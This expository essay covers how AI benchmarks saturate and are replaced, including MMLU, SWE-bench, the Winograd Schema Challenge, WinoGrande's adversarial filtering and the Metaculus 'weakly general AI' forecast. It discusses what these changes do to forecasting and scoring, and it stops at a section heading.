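# Replacing saturated AI benchmarks: what it does to forecasts of AI progress

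## Benchmarks, saturation and harder successors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions in law or chemistry, while others require the system to repair faulty software. On most well-known benchmarks, the best systems' scores have risen from low to near the maximum within a few years, and on some within months. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score too close together for it to distinguish between them. They then usually replace it with a harder successor benchmark, on which scores start low again.

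People who forecast AI progress use past benchmark scores to estimate how fast it is moving, state their predictions as future scores, and later use the actual scores to measure how wrong they were. The question here is how much of this they can still do when a benchmark is replaced.

### What a score can show

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a system gets right, but the usable range is narrower than 0 to 100%. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for example, is a multiple-choice test from 2020 with subjects from history to genetics, and blind guessing earns 25% on it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts its practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. After GPT-4, fewer than seven points remained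 below the ceiling, so the drop from a 42-point gain to a 4-point gain does not by itself show that progress collapsed.

A task that every leading system fails carries no information about which is better, just like a task that they all solve. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) express a task's power to distinguish between systems as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the task's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current systems, and z (between 0 and 1) is the extent to which developers or their models already know the task. φ peaks where difficulty matches capability and falls on both sides. When a hard test is new, systems can improve a good deal before their scores rise. Steady growth in ability therefore appears as a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. Extrapolating from the slow start gives forecasts that are too low, and extrapolating from the steep middle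 gives forecasts that are too high.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by a team from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tested whether differences between models can still be measured when all of them have perfect scores. The team took older benchmarks and set aside the tasks that the three strongest models of the preceding half-year had all solved. From the next half-year's models, they kept only the correct solutions to those tasks, so that every model had a perfect record. A language model then compared the solutions in pairs, and the team used its verdicts to predict how each newer model would do on the harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed that every newer model equalled the average older one, which shows that the perfect scores had hidden real differences. The method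 is still an unreliable substitute for a working benchmark. In mathematics and science, it did no better than that assumption in four of the ten periods tested, and it underrated the first "reasoning" models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls what information the model gets and keeps, and what actions it can take. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a set of software repairs with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Any score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an ability nobody can measure directly, such as skill at software engineering.

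### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

The most systematic evidence on saturation comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), who examined 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed. The definition does not consider human performance, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. If the leading models are indistinguishable at a low score, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

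To put a number on this they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and divide the gap by its expected noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, with SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

where n is the number of test items. (Ordinary sampling theory would divide by n. They use its square root so that a few enormous tests do not dominate.) The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks into the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models lay between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap is one point and the noise 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge, the gap was 11.4 points and the index 0.22.

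By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated (an index of 0.7 or more), and 14 of those were above 0.9. The count is uncertain, partly because the formula doesn't require a high absolute score and so also includes benchmarks on which progress has stalled. LiveBench, whose makers regularly refresh its questions, reached 0.99 while the leading models scored around 79%. When Akhtar and colleagues varied the formula's settings, fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a much cruder rule and found a similar proportion, with 27 of 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google having seen a score of at least 80%. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025.

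Several precautions that benchmark designers trust made no visible difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful gap between public tests and those with secret questions, though only four of the 60 tests had secret questions. Tests with free-form answers did not outlast multiple-choice tests, and tests with varied wording did not reliably outlast those built from templates. Multilingual tests no longer seemed to hold up better than English-only ones once the researchers accounted for age, since the multilingual tests were on average 16 months younger. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

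Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis of all these factors. Age alone had a modest effect that was not statistically significant. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly an artifact of the formula, in which more items mean less noise. Forecasters therefore cannot rely on any common precaution to keep a test informative until a prediction comes due.

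### From old tests to new ones

GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks introduced by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), challenged the best systems for little more than a year. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave the tasks to non-experts after a short briefing and found that they scored only about three points higher than the best system. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, was released the same year.

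Coding tests have a messier history. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave its reasons for no longer reporting scores on it. Progress had slowed, and of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. Leading models could also recite parts of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI instead recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which excludes trivial edits of one to ten lines. Scores on it rose sharply within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

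More candidates had appeared by June 2026. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents 150 tasks with grading criteria from open-source maintainers, and Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) gives the first results. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduces 20 very long tasks, on which agents used an average of 27 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

| Older test | Best score at launch | Later best score | Later test | Early results on the later test | Sources |
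|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (2018) | 70.0 | 83.9 (May 2019) | SuperGLUE (2019) | above the human level within 18 months | Nangia and Bowman; Esposito and Zhang |
| MMLU (2020) | 43.9% | 90.2% (2025) | MMLU-Pro (2024); Humanity's Last Exam (early 2025) | 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam | Lee |
| SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) | 33.2% | 80.9% (February 2026) | SWE-Bench Pro (September 2025) | 23.3% | OpenAI; OpenAI; OpenAI |
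| SWE-Bench Pro (September 2025) | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | FrontierCode (June 2026); SWE-Marathon (June 2026) | 13.4% on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks; under 30% on SWE-Marathon | OpenAI; Hyrax; *SWE-Marathon* |

Even a benchmark's launch score can be uncertain. OpenAI starts the SWE-Bench Pro series at 23.3%, while Deng and colleagues list the best result as 43.6% on the same 731 public tasks and only 17.8% on a separate set bought from start-ups. High scores can also be misleading. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a pass rate of 80.3% must include some of the broken ones, which models can pass when a task's checks are too lax.

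Successor benchmarks in coding have also become small, because hard tasks take a long time to write. Cognition estimates 40 hours of work per task for FrontierCode. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so one more success raises the score by five percentage points.

### Tests built from failures

Besides choosing hard material, some designers use adversarial filtering, in which they test candidate questions on current AI systems and discard the ones the systems already solve.

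Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions with four options each, and the best available model knows the answers to 600. It guesses on the other 400 and gets about 100 right. The designer removes the 700 questions the model answered correctly and publishes the remaining 300. The model's score on the published test is 0%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. If the model had known 900 answers, about 75 questions would have remained, and its score would still have been 0%. The model's first score on such a test results from the filtering and doesn't measure how far the model is from mastering the subject.

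Some of the early improvement also comes from how the questions were selected. If the same model guesses again on the 300 questions, it will score near 25% without having improved, and a different model of equal overall ability will correctly answer some questions that the first happened to miss. A jump from 0 to 25% in the first months may therefore reflect no progress at all. The failures are still real, and a collection of them is useful to anyone who wants to repair a model. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that adversarial design may also help a benchmark last.

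### Moving goalposts and the AI effect

Harder tests prompt complaints that critics of AI are moving the goalposts, or changing the criterion for success after someone has met it or is about to. A long-standing form of this complaint concerns the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described this tendency in the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think* and called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's practical successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had remarked in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as "just computation".

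Chess is the standard example. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the victory to brute-force search. Some philosophers defend this kind of reclassification. They argue that people who deny that a chess program is intelligent may be drawing a real conceptual distinction rather than protecting their pride.

Someone moves the goalposts when they have named one test as the mark of an ability and then ask for its successor instead. Publishing a successor benchmark does not do this by itself. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, later co-authored Humanity's Last Exam, and no model's MMLU score changed as a result. Outsiders can seldom tell whether someone has moved the goalposts, because few people write down in advance what a given score would convince them of.

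### How a forecasting question works

Forecasting questions need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding how the question is settled. For a hypothetical question about the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2027, the criteria might specify the version of the test, the deadline, the publications that count as evidence and the tools that a system may use.

A forecaster answers with a probability distribution over the possible scores. The median is the score with half of the probability on either side. An 80% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result, for example scores from 60% to 92%.

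Once the result is known, organisers often grade forecasts on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Someone who believes the probability is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. For a full distribution, organisers often take the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the actual result, which gives a very poor score to a narrow distribution in the wrong place. A single result is little evidence of skill, but over many questions, about 80% of a good forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the truth. In forecasting tournaments,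 many people answer the same questions, and organisers call generalists with a strong record in earlier contests superforecasters.

This way of grading forecasts doesn't work when scores are near a benchmark's ceiling. In 2024, anyone who predicted a best MMLU score of around 90% for the following year was going to do well, whether they expected AI to progress slowly or quickly.

### What a replacement can cost a forecaster

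Replacing a benchmark can leave forecasters without a continuous series of scores. Lee points out that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU but that nobody can readily say by how much, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods or predict future ones. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety, which runs a public dashboard of AI capabilities, now tracks SWE-Bench Pro as developers leave SWE-bench Verified. Scores can rise or fall when the benchmark changes. When OpenAI and the makers of the original SWE-bench screened out its unfair tasks in 2024 to create the Verified version, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. A chart that joined the two series would show the model's skill doubling, although the model had not changed. Statisticians can try to link benchmarks using models tested on both, but this requires further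 assumptions.

Old forecasting questions can also become impossible to settle. Deveci and Ataman observed that developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 had a reported score on MMLU or MATH-500. A question about when a developer will report 95% on MMLU may therefore never resolve. A missing score also wouldn't prove that the test is saturated, since a developer may leave out a result to save money or to make a model look better.

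Replacing benchmarks makes it harder for forecasters to learn clear lessons from their errors, and this is the hardest loss to notice. Imagine a forecaster who predicted in September 2025 that the best SWE-Bench Pro score would reach 50% within eight months, and then saw it reach 80.3%. The natural lesson is to expect faster progress next time. After OpenAI's audit, the forecaster could instead blame the broken tasks. After the first FrontierCode results, in which the best model scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks, the forecaster could decide that the cautious forecast had been right about real programming all along. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely one had thought an outcome once it is known, makes it easier to settle on the most flattering of these explanations.

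## Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a test of common sense. Years before any system came close to passing, its designers published what they thought a pass would show. Readers can use that text to check who later changed the criterion for success and whether they had good reason to.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) gives this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Readers take "it" to mean the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", they take it to mean the suitcase. Most people see the answer at once and don't notice that the pronoun is ambiguous. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who used the first such pair in a 1972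 thesis.

A test contains one sentence from each pair, chosen at random to guard against shortcuts. Someone who always picked the noun nearest to the pronoun would be right about one sentence in a pair and wrong about the other, and so would score about 50%, the same as by guessing. The designers also ruled out pairs that could be solved by word association. One sentence described a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast. Since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in print, they changed the racecar to a delivery truck. They called suitable schemas "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large collection of English text would be of little help.

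Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking, in the full sense usually reserved for people. They preferred to defend a weaker claim, that it was behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. They called the test "far beyond the current state of the art". Their published criterion was a system's score, and they believed that a system would need commonsense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else to pass. If statistical methods worked better than explicitly written knowledge, they wrote, "so be it". But they also said that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test.

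### From chance to 90%

The only competition took place in 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Winograd schemas are hard to write, so the first round used 60 pronoun questions that the organisers had mostly collected from published texts. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) report that 21 people tested on the material gave the intended answer 91% of the time. A contestant needed 90% to reach a second round with real Winograd schemas and a chance at $25,000. In *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, the same organisers list six systems from four teams. The best scored 48.3%, or 58.3% after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files.

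The second round never took place. Commonsense Reasoning, the organization that promoted the contest, later announced that the sponsor had withdrawn and the prize was no longer offered. After that, a forecasting question about whether anyone would win the prize could not have resolved yes, however good the systems became.

Researchers instead measured progress on a public collection of 273 sentences, most of them by Davis, who could write about three pairs an hour. Most of the successful systems were language models, which estimate how probable a piece of text is. Early ones replaced the pronoun with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and picked the more probable sentence. From 2019, researchers got better results by first training general-purpose models, such as Google's BERT and T5 or Facebook's RoBERTa, on large numbers of similar questions. The scores below come from *The Defeat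 of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history of the test. WinoGrande is the test's much larger successor.

| Date | System | 273 Winograd sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and web searches | 57.1% | – |
| June 2018 | Several language models combined | 63.7% | – |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | – |
| May 2019 | BERT, trained on similar questions | 72.5% | – |
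| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| March 2020 | T5, trained on WinoGrande | – | 84.6% |
| May 2020 | T5, trained on WinoGrande and other question sets | – | 89.4% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, with few or no examples | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| February 2021 | T5, trained on WinoGrande and related tests | – | 91.3% |

Most estimates of human accuracy on the original sentences lie between 92% and 97%, so the 90.1% reached in November 2019 was close to the human level. That score would also have met the contest's 90% threshold, although the contest's questions were secret and the original sentences had been on the web for years.

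The format of the questions partly explains the earlier failure. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, presented Winograd schemas as statements to mark true or false, and systems built on BERT did no better on them than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019, Kocijan and colleagues turned the statements back into choices between two nouns, trained BERT on similar questions and reached 74.7%.

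Between June 2018 and May 2019, the best score in the table rose by 8.8 points, or 0.8 points a month. A forecaster who extrapolated from that pace would have expected it to reach 90% in about March 2021, 16 months later than it did. One reason the score rose faster after May 2019 is that researchers also used WinoGrande's questions to train models for the old test.

### Building WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) released the first version of *WinoGrande* in July of that year, when the best score they knew of on the original Winograd schemas was about 72%. They argued that even schemas carefully written by experts contain patterns that a statistical model can exploit. To get a larger and more varied set of questions, they paid crowd workers $0.40 per pair and had them include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Three other workers checked each question, and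 about 50,000 of 56,000 passed.

The team then applied AFLITE, a form of adversarial filtering. In the July version it worked as follows:

1. They trained BERT on 6,000 of the questions and discarded these. They then used BERT to turn each of the remaining 44,000 or so into a list of numbers that summarises its text.
2. They drew 15,000 questions at random, trained a simple linear classifier to predict the right answers from the numbers, and recorded its predictions for all the other questions. They did this 64 times with different random draws.
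3. For each question, they calculated the share of these predictions that were right.
4. They deleted the 500 questions with the highest shares, sparing any with a share below 75%.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until a round deleted fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 15,000 remained.

A linear classifier only adds up weighted numbers, so if it repeatedly gets a question right, the wording probably reveals the answer. In one pair that the filter caught, a rock keeps its balance on a mountain while a log tumbles down, and the question is which was "better situated for stability". A system can learn to match a favourable phrase with the object that fared well, without any knowledge of rocks.

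The filter left 25,680 questions, on which the best system scored 61.6% and people scored 90.8%. By the final version in November, the team had replaced BERT in the filter with the stronger RoBERTa, as *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes, and 12,282 questions remained. RoBERTa still scored 79.1% on the new test set, against 94% for people. The best machine score had risen by 17.5 points in four months, despite the stronger filter.

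WinoGrande did not stay difficult for much longer than the original Winograd schemas had after the first strong results on them. The best system was within five points of the human score by May 2020 and within three by February 2021. Kocijan and colleagues write that the filtering postponed human-level scores "only briefly".

Later scores are lower. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model from Google. GPT-4 had seen only a few example questions, whereas the record-holder of 2021 had trained on thousands. Plotting the scores as one series could therefore wrongly suggest that language models got worse between 2021 and 2023.

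The filtering also damaged the safeguard that made the original test attractive, because it often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other. A system that ignores the key word can beat chance on a question without a twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a third of the questions had no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Some questions were also badly written. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

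### Passing without common sense

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to grade but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They say it was a mistake to assume that a machine must use common sense to resolve these pronouns just because people do. A model trained on vast amounts of text can learn enough linguistic patterns to pick the right noun, yet be unable to use the relevant fact for another task, such as planning how to load a container. Two of those colleagues, Davis and Morgenstern, had helped design the test, so the conclusion is partly an admission of error.

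Elazar, Zhang and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence in *Back to Square One* (2021). They trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and gave it a point only if it answered both sentences of a pair correctly. Its score on the original Winograd sentences fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. These percentages correspond to 28 errors in 272 sentences, each in a different pair. In every pair it failed, the model therefore picked the same noun for both sentences, as if the key word made no difference. Guessing would get only 25% of pairs right, so the stricter scoring lowers the estimate of the model's skill but doesn't show that it had none.

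Elazar and colleagues ran a more damaging test, in which they deleted both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and gave the model the nouns only as answer options. People could not properly solve these fragments, yet RoBERTa got both sentences right in 40.4% of pairs, well above the 25% expected from chance. On WinoGrande it scored 31.1%, which suggests that the filter had removed many but not all of the giveaways. WinoGrande's unpaired questions seem to have been easier. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole development set (questions for trying out systems before the final test) but 71.5% on the paired questions, which implies about 84% on the unpaired ones.

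Elazar and colleagues also tested six models before any training on pronoun questions. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and had each model choose between the two key words, such as "large" and "small" to complete "the trophy is too ...". On WinoGrande, no model got more than 20.8% of the pairs right. They inferred that most of the progress came from training on similar questions, which can teach a model relevant facts as well as the format. One WinoGrande training question includes the fact that steel is harder than wood, and to answer one of the original schemas, a model must decide whether a ball that crashes through a table is made of steel.

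GPT-3's results count against this explanation, because the model was given at most a few dozen examples and still scored 88.3% on the original sentences and 77.7% on WinoGrande. The 88.3% may be inflated, since some of the original questions were in its training text. But Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis doesn't extend to such models. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, which makes it harder still to attribute success on these questions to special training.

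Researchers had also checked whether systems that chose the right noun could recognise the right explanation for it. Kocijan and colleagues report that, as of 2022, the systems generally could not. A 2019 system could therefore reach 90% with considerable help from word associations and practice on similar questions, and its score overstated its common sense. The experiments do not show that it had no common sense. They also cannot settle how much today's far stronger models have, because the models tested date from 2021 or earlier.

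### Warnings before and after the pass

One could object that everybody accepted the test until a machine passed it, and only then did critics discover the flaw. The dates partly support this objection. *Back to Square One* appeared in 2021 and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* in 2022, both after the 90.1% score of November 2019. The designers had written in 2012 that a pass would be strong evidence of thinking, so their criterion did change.

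Other people had objected much earlier. Kocijan and colleagues reproduce an email of 5 February 2011 in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. According to their account, the language researcher Ed Hovy said the same year that it was the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve with the right resources. They also recall that Craig Boutilier, in the audience at a 2012 conference, asked whether a pass alone would convince the designers that a system was intelligent. The email was private, and Kocijan and colleagues already knew the outcome when they published the spoken remarks. Still, they had little reason to invent warnings that they had not acted on.

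Better evidence comes from Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, who first posted *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* in November 2018, when the best score on the full set was below 64%. They found that word associations could settle 13.5% of the sentences. A combination of 14 language models scored 83.8% on those and 60.6% on the others. They also swapped the two candidate answers wherever this left the reasoning intact, such as the names in a sentence about Emma passing a ball to Janie. A swap should reverse the correct answer without changing the difficulty, but the same system's accuracy on these sentences fell from 63.4% to 53.4% after the swap. They concluded that state-of-the-art scores did not necessarily imply strong commonsense reasoning.

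They published this warning a year before a machine reached 90%. Sakaguchi and colleagues repeated it in July 2019 about their own record score of 77.6%. The reply is therefore true of the designers but not of the critics as a group.

### When a changed criterion is justified

Even the designers may have had good reason to change their minds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what a good reason would be. If A means that a system has the ability in question, then

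P(A | pass) = P(pass | A) P(A) / [P(pass | A) P(A) + P(pass | not A) P(not A)]

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has common sense, and that a system with common sense would pass the test 95% of the time. If a system without common sense would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the forecaster's estimate to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. If a system without common sense would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the estimate to only 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.54), or about 15%.

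The difference comes entirely from the chance of a false pass, P(pass | not A). Changing the criterion is justified by new evidence about this chance, not by disappointment at the result, and the size of the change should match the evidence. RoBERTa's success on sentences without nouns is such evidence, because it reveals a weakness in the test that any other system could also exploit. The 60% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often systems without common sense pass.

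A pass can also be evidence against the test itself, so a forecaster can reasonably trust a test less after a machine passes it. Suppose the forecaster had thought it equally likely that the chance of a false pass was 5% or 60%. A pass would then raise the forecaster's probability that the machine has common sense from 10% to about 25%. It would also raise the probability that the test is weak, with the 60% false-pass rate, from 50% to 82%, because a weak test is easier to pass.

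However, a forecaster who had been 90% sure that the test was sound should end up at about 50% for common sense, and would need further evidence to go down to 15%. The conclusions people can justify afterwards depend on how much they trusted the test beforehand, so a dated record of that trust is useful. If a critic decides after every pass that a system without the ability would also have passed 95% of the time, the critic's belief in the ability stays at 10%, and no test could change it.

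By this standard, WinoGrande was a justified successor. Sakaguchi and colleagues kept the same target, described a flaw for which others had already published evidence, and released their first version while the old test was still unsolved. It is less certain that they reduced the chance of a false pass, because the filter removed twins as well as giveaways. Requiring explanations might have reduced that chance further, but *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) points out that lists of possible explanations would make the questions even harder to write, and that free-form explanations would make the answers harder to evaluate.

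### Recording the miss

A better understanding of the test doesn't change the date on which a system passed it. A forecaster who in 2016 gave a 10% chance that some system would reach 90% on the 273 sentences by the end of 2019 would get a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible. Learning that RoBERTa relied partly on word associations should lower the forecaster's P(A | pass), but the forecast of the pass remains just as wrong. Likewise, someone who in 2016 gave an 80% chance of a 90% score by the end of 2018 would get 0.64, and couldn't improve that score by arguing that the test was never a good measure of common sense.

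The forecaster can also learn from the miss. Perhaps they chose a late date because the task seemed to require common sense, which seemed far off. Machines then passed the test in a way the forecaster had dismissed. The forecaster may not need to change their estimate for common sense, but they should now expect machines to pass other tests before having the abilities those tests are meant to measure, especially tests made of many short questions of one type. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any such test can adequately measure commonsense reasoning. A forecaster who blamed the 2019 miss on a flawed test and learnt nothing else from it would probably have predicted too late a date for WinoGrande as well, even though its designers had tried to remove the flaw.

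It helps to write down two forecasts in advance: when a system will reach the score, and how likely a system with that score is to have the ability. Some forecasting questions, such as the one about "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus, use a Winograd score as a condition. Such a condition can settle only the forecast about the score.

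## Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened on 18 January 2020 with four tests, including WinoGrande, on which no system had yet reached 80%. Researchers have since moved on to much harder tests, but forecasters on this question are still predicting when one system will pass the original four.

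Its author, a user named Anthony, chose tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. To resolve the question, an AI system must be able to:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande;
3. reach the 75th percentile of human candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as set in about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
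4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all this. Several specialised programs joined together don't count. The system should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

### How far systems have met the criteria

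According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, posted in February 2026 that the Atari game was the only requirement left to meet. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. All three claims are open to challenge under the question's wording.

In the Loebner contests, judges exchanged typed messages with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. No program ever won the silver medal, and the last contest was in 2019, before the Metaculus question opened. Metaculus's administrators say they interpret the question's Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, since Loebner judges had tested chatbots with Winograd schemas. The best-known evidence of a pass is a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which participants took GPT-4.5 for the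 human 73% of the time. A trader on *AGI When?*, a prediction market about a stricter Turing test, pointed out that the conversations had lasted only five minutes.

A well-informed judge can also easily spot most commercial models by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because they refuse in a recognisable style. Passing may require a system built or adapted specifically to impersonate a person, which AI companies have little reason to make. On Metaculus, 791 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 60% in the question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* In December 2024, the question was closed to new forecasts but had not been resolved.

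The Winograd criterion is the easiest to check. Google's T5 met it on WinoGrande in February 2021, thirteen months after the question opened. T5 had received special training, which the criterion doesn't forbid. GPT-3 is a strange choice for Mollick's list, because its best-known scores on the original sentences and on WinoGrande were both below 90%.

The SAT score stopped being an obstacle in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, well above the 2016 75th percentile of 600. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger problem. Exams from 2015 to 2020 are widely available on the web, so a model trained on web text has very likely been trained on more than the nine allowed, and developers seldom publish their training data. A developer could meet the limit by filtering the exams out before training. Unless one does, forecasters have to guess how strictly Metaculus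 will apply a rule that outsiders can't check.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for a program that learns by trial and error, because the player must make a long series of exact moves before earning any points. In 2018 a program from OpenAI sometimes found all 24 rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who designs software for learning, thought a specially adapted GPT-4 could meet the first three criteria but would have difficulty with the game, because it responded too slowly to play in real time. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) instead ranked the Turing test as the hardest criterion, because it is the only one with an opponent looking for weaknesses.

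Learning an unfamiliar game quickly is now much less of an obstacle. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. Those puzzles don't test quick reactions, so the result doesn't count as passing Montezuma's Revenge, but it suggests that a serious attempt could succeed. Some forecasters expected success about now. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a limit of 30 minutes instead of 100 hours, had a median forecast of January 2026 in one reading.

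Even if Mollick is right about every test he ticked off, the passes come from three different models. AGI Society makes the same point about GPT-6 Astra, since the only Turing test evidence comes from earlier GPT models. Someone would have to run one system through all four tests and publish the results, and there is no prize for doing so.

### How the forecast has moved

The question was still open in the second half of 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters and 682 comments. In the table, the middle half is the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The figure for early 2020 is inferred from a report in The Decoder that a later median of January 2026 was about 25 years earlier than the first forecasts.

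| Date of forecast | Median date | Middle half | Wait until the median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | – | about 31 years | The Decoder |
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 24 months | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 21 months | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 months | Metaculus |
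| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 24 months | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 24 months | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 10 to 13 months | Metaculus |

The median was even earlier than any of these, at 18 October 2025, when a trader opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* Both that date and January 2026 passed without a resolution. Neither miss proves that the forecasts were bad, since a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date, but together they fit a pattern in which the expected resolution stayed about two years away from December 2024 to June 2026, even though AI systems improved greatly.

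### The dispute over the criteria

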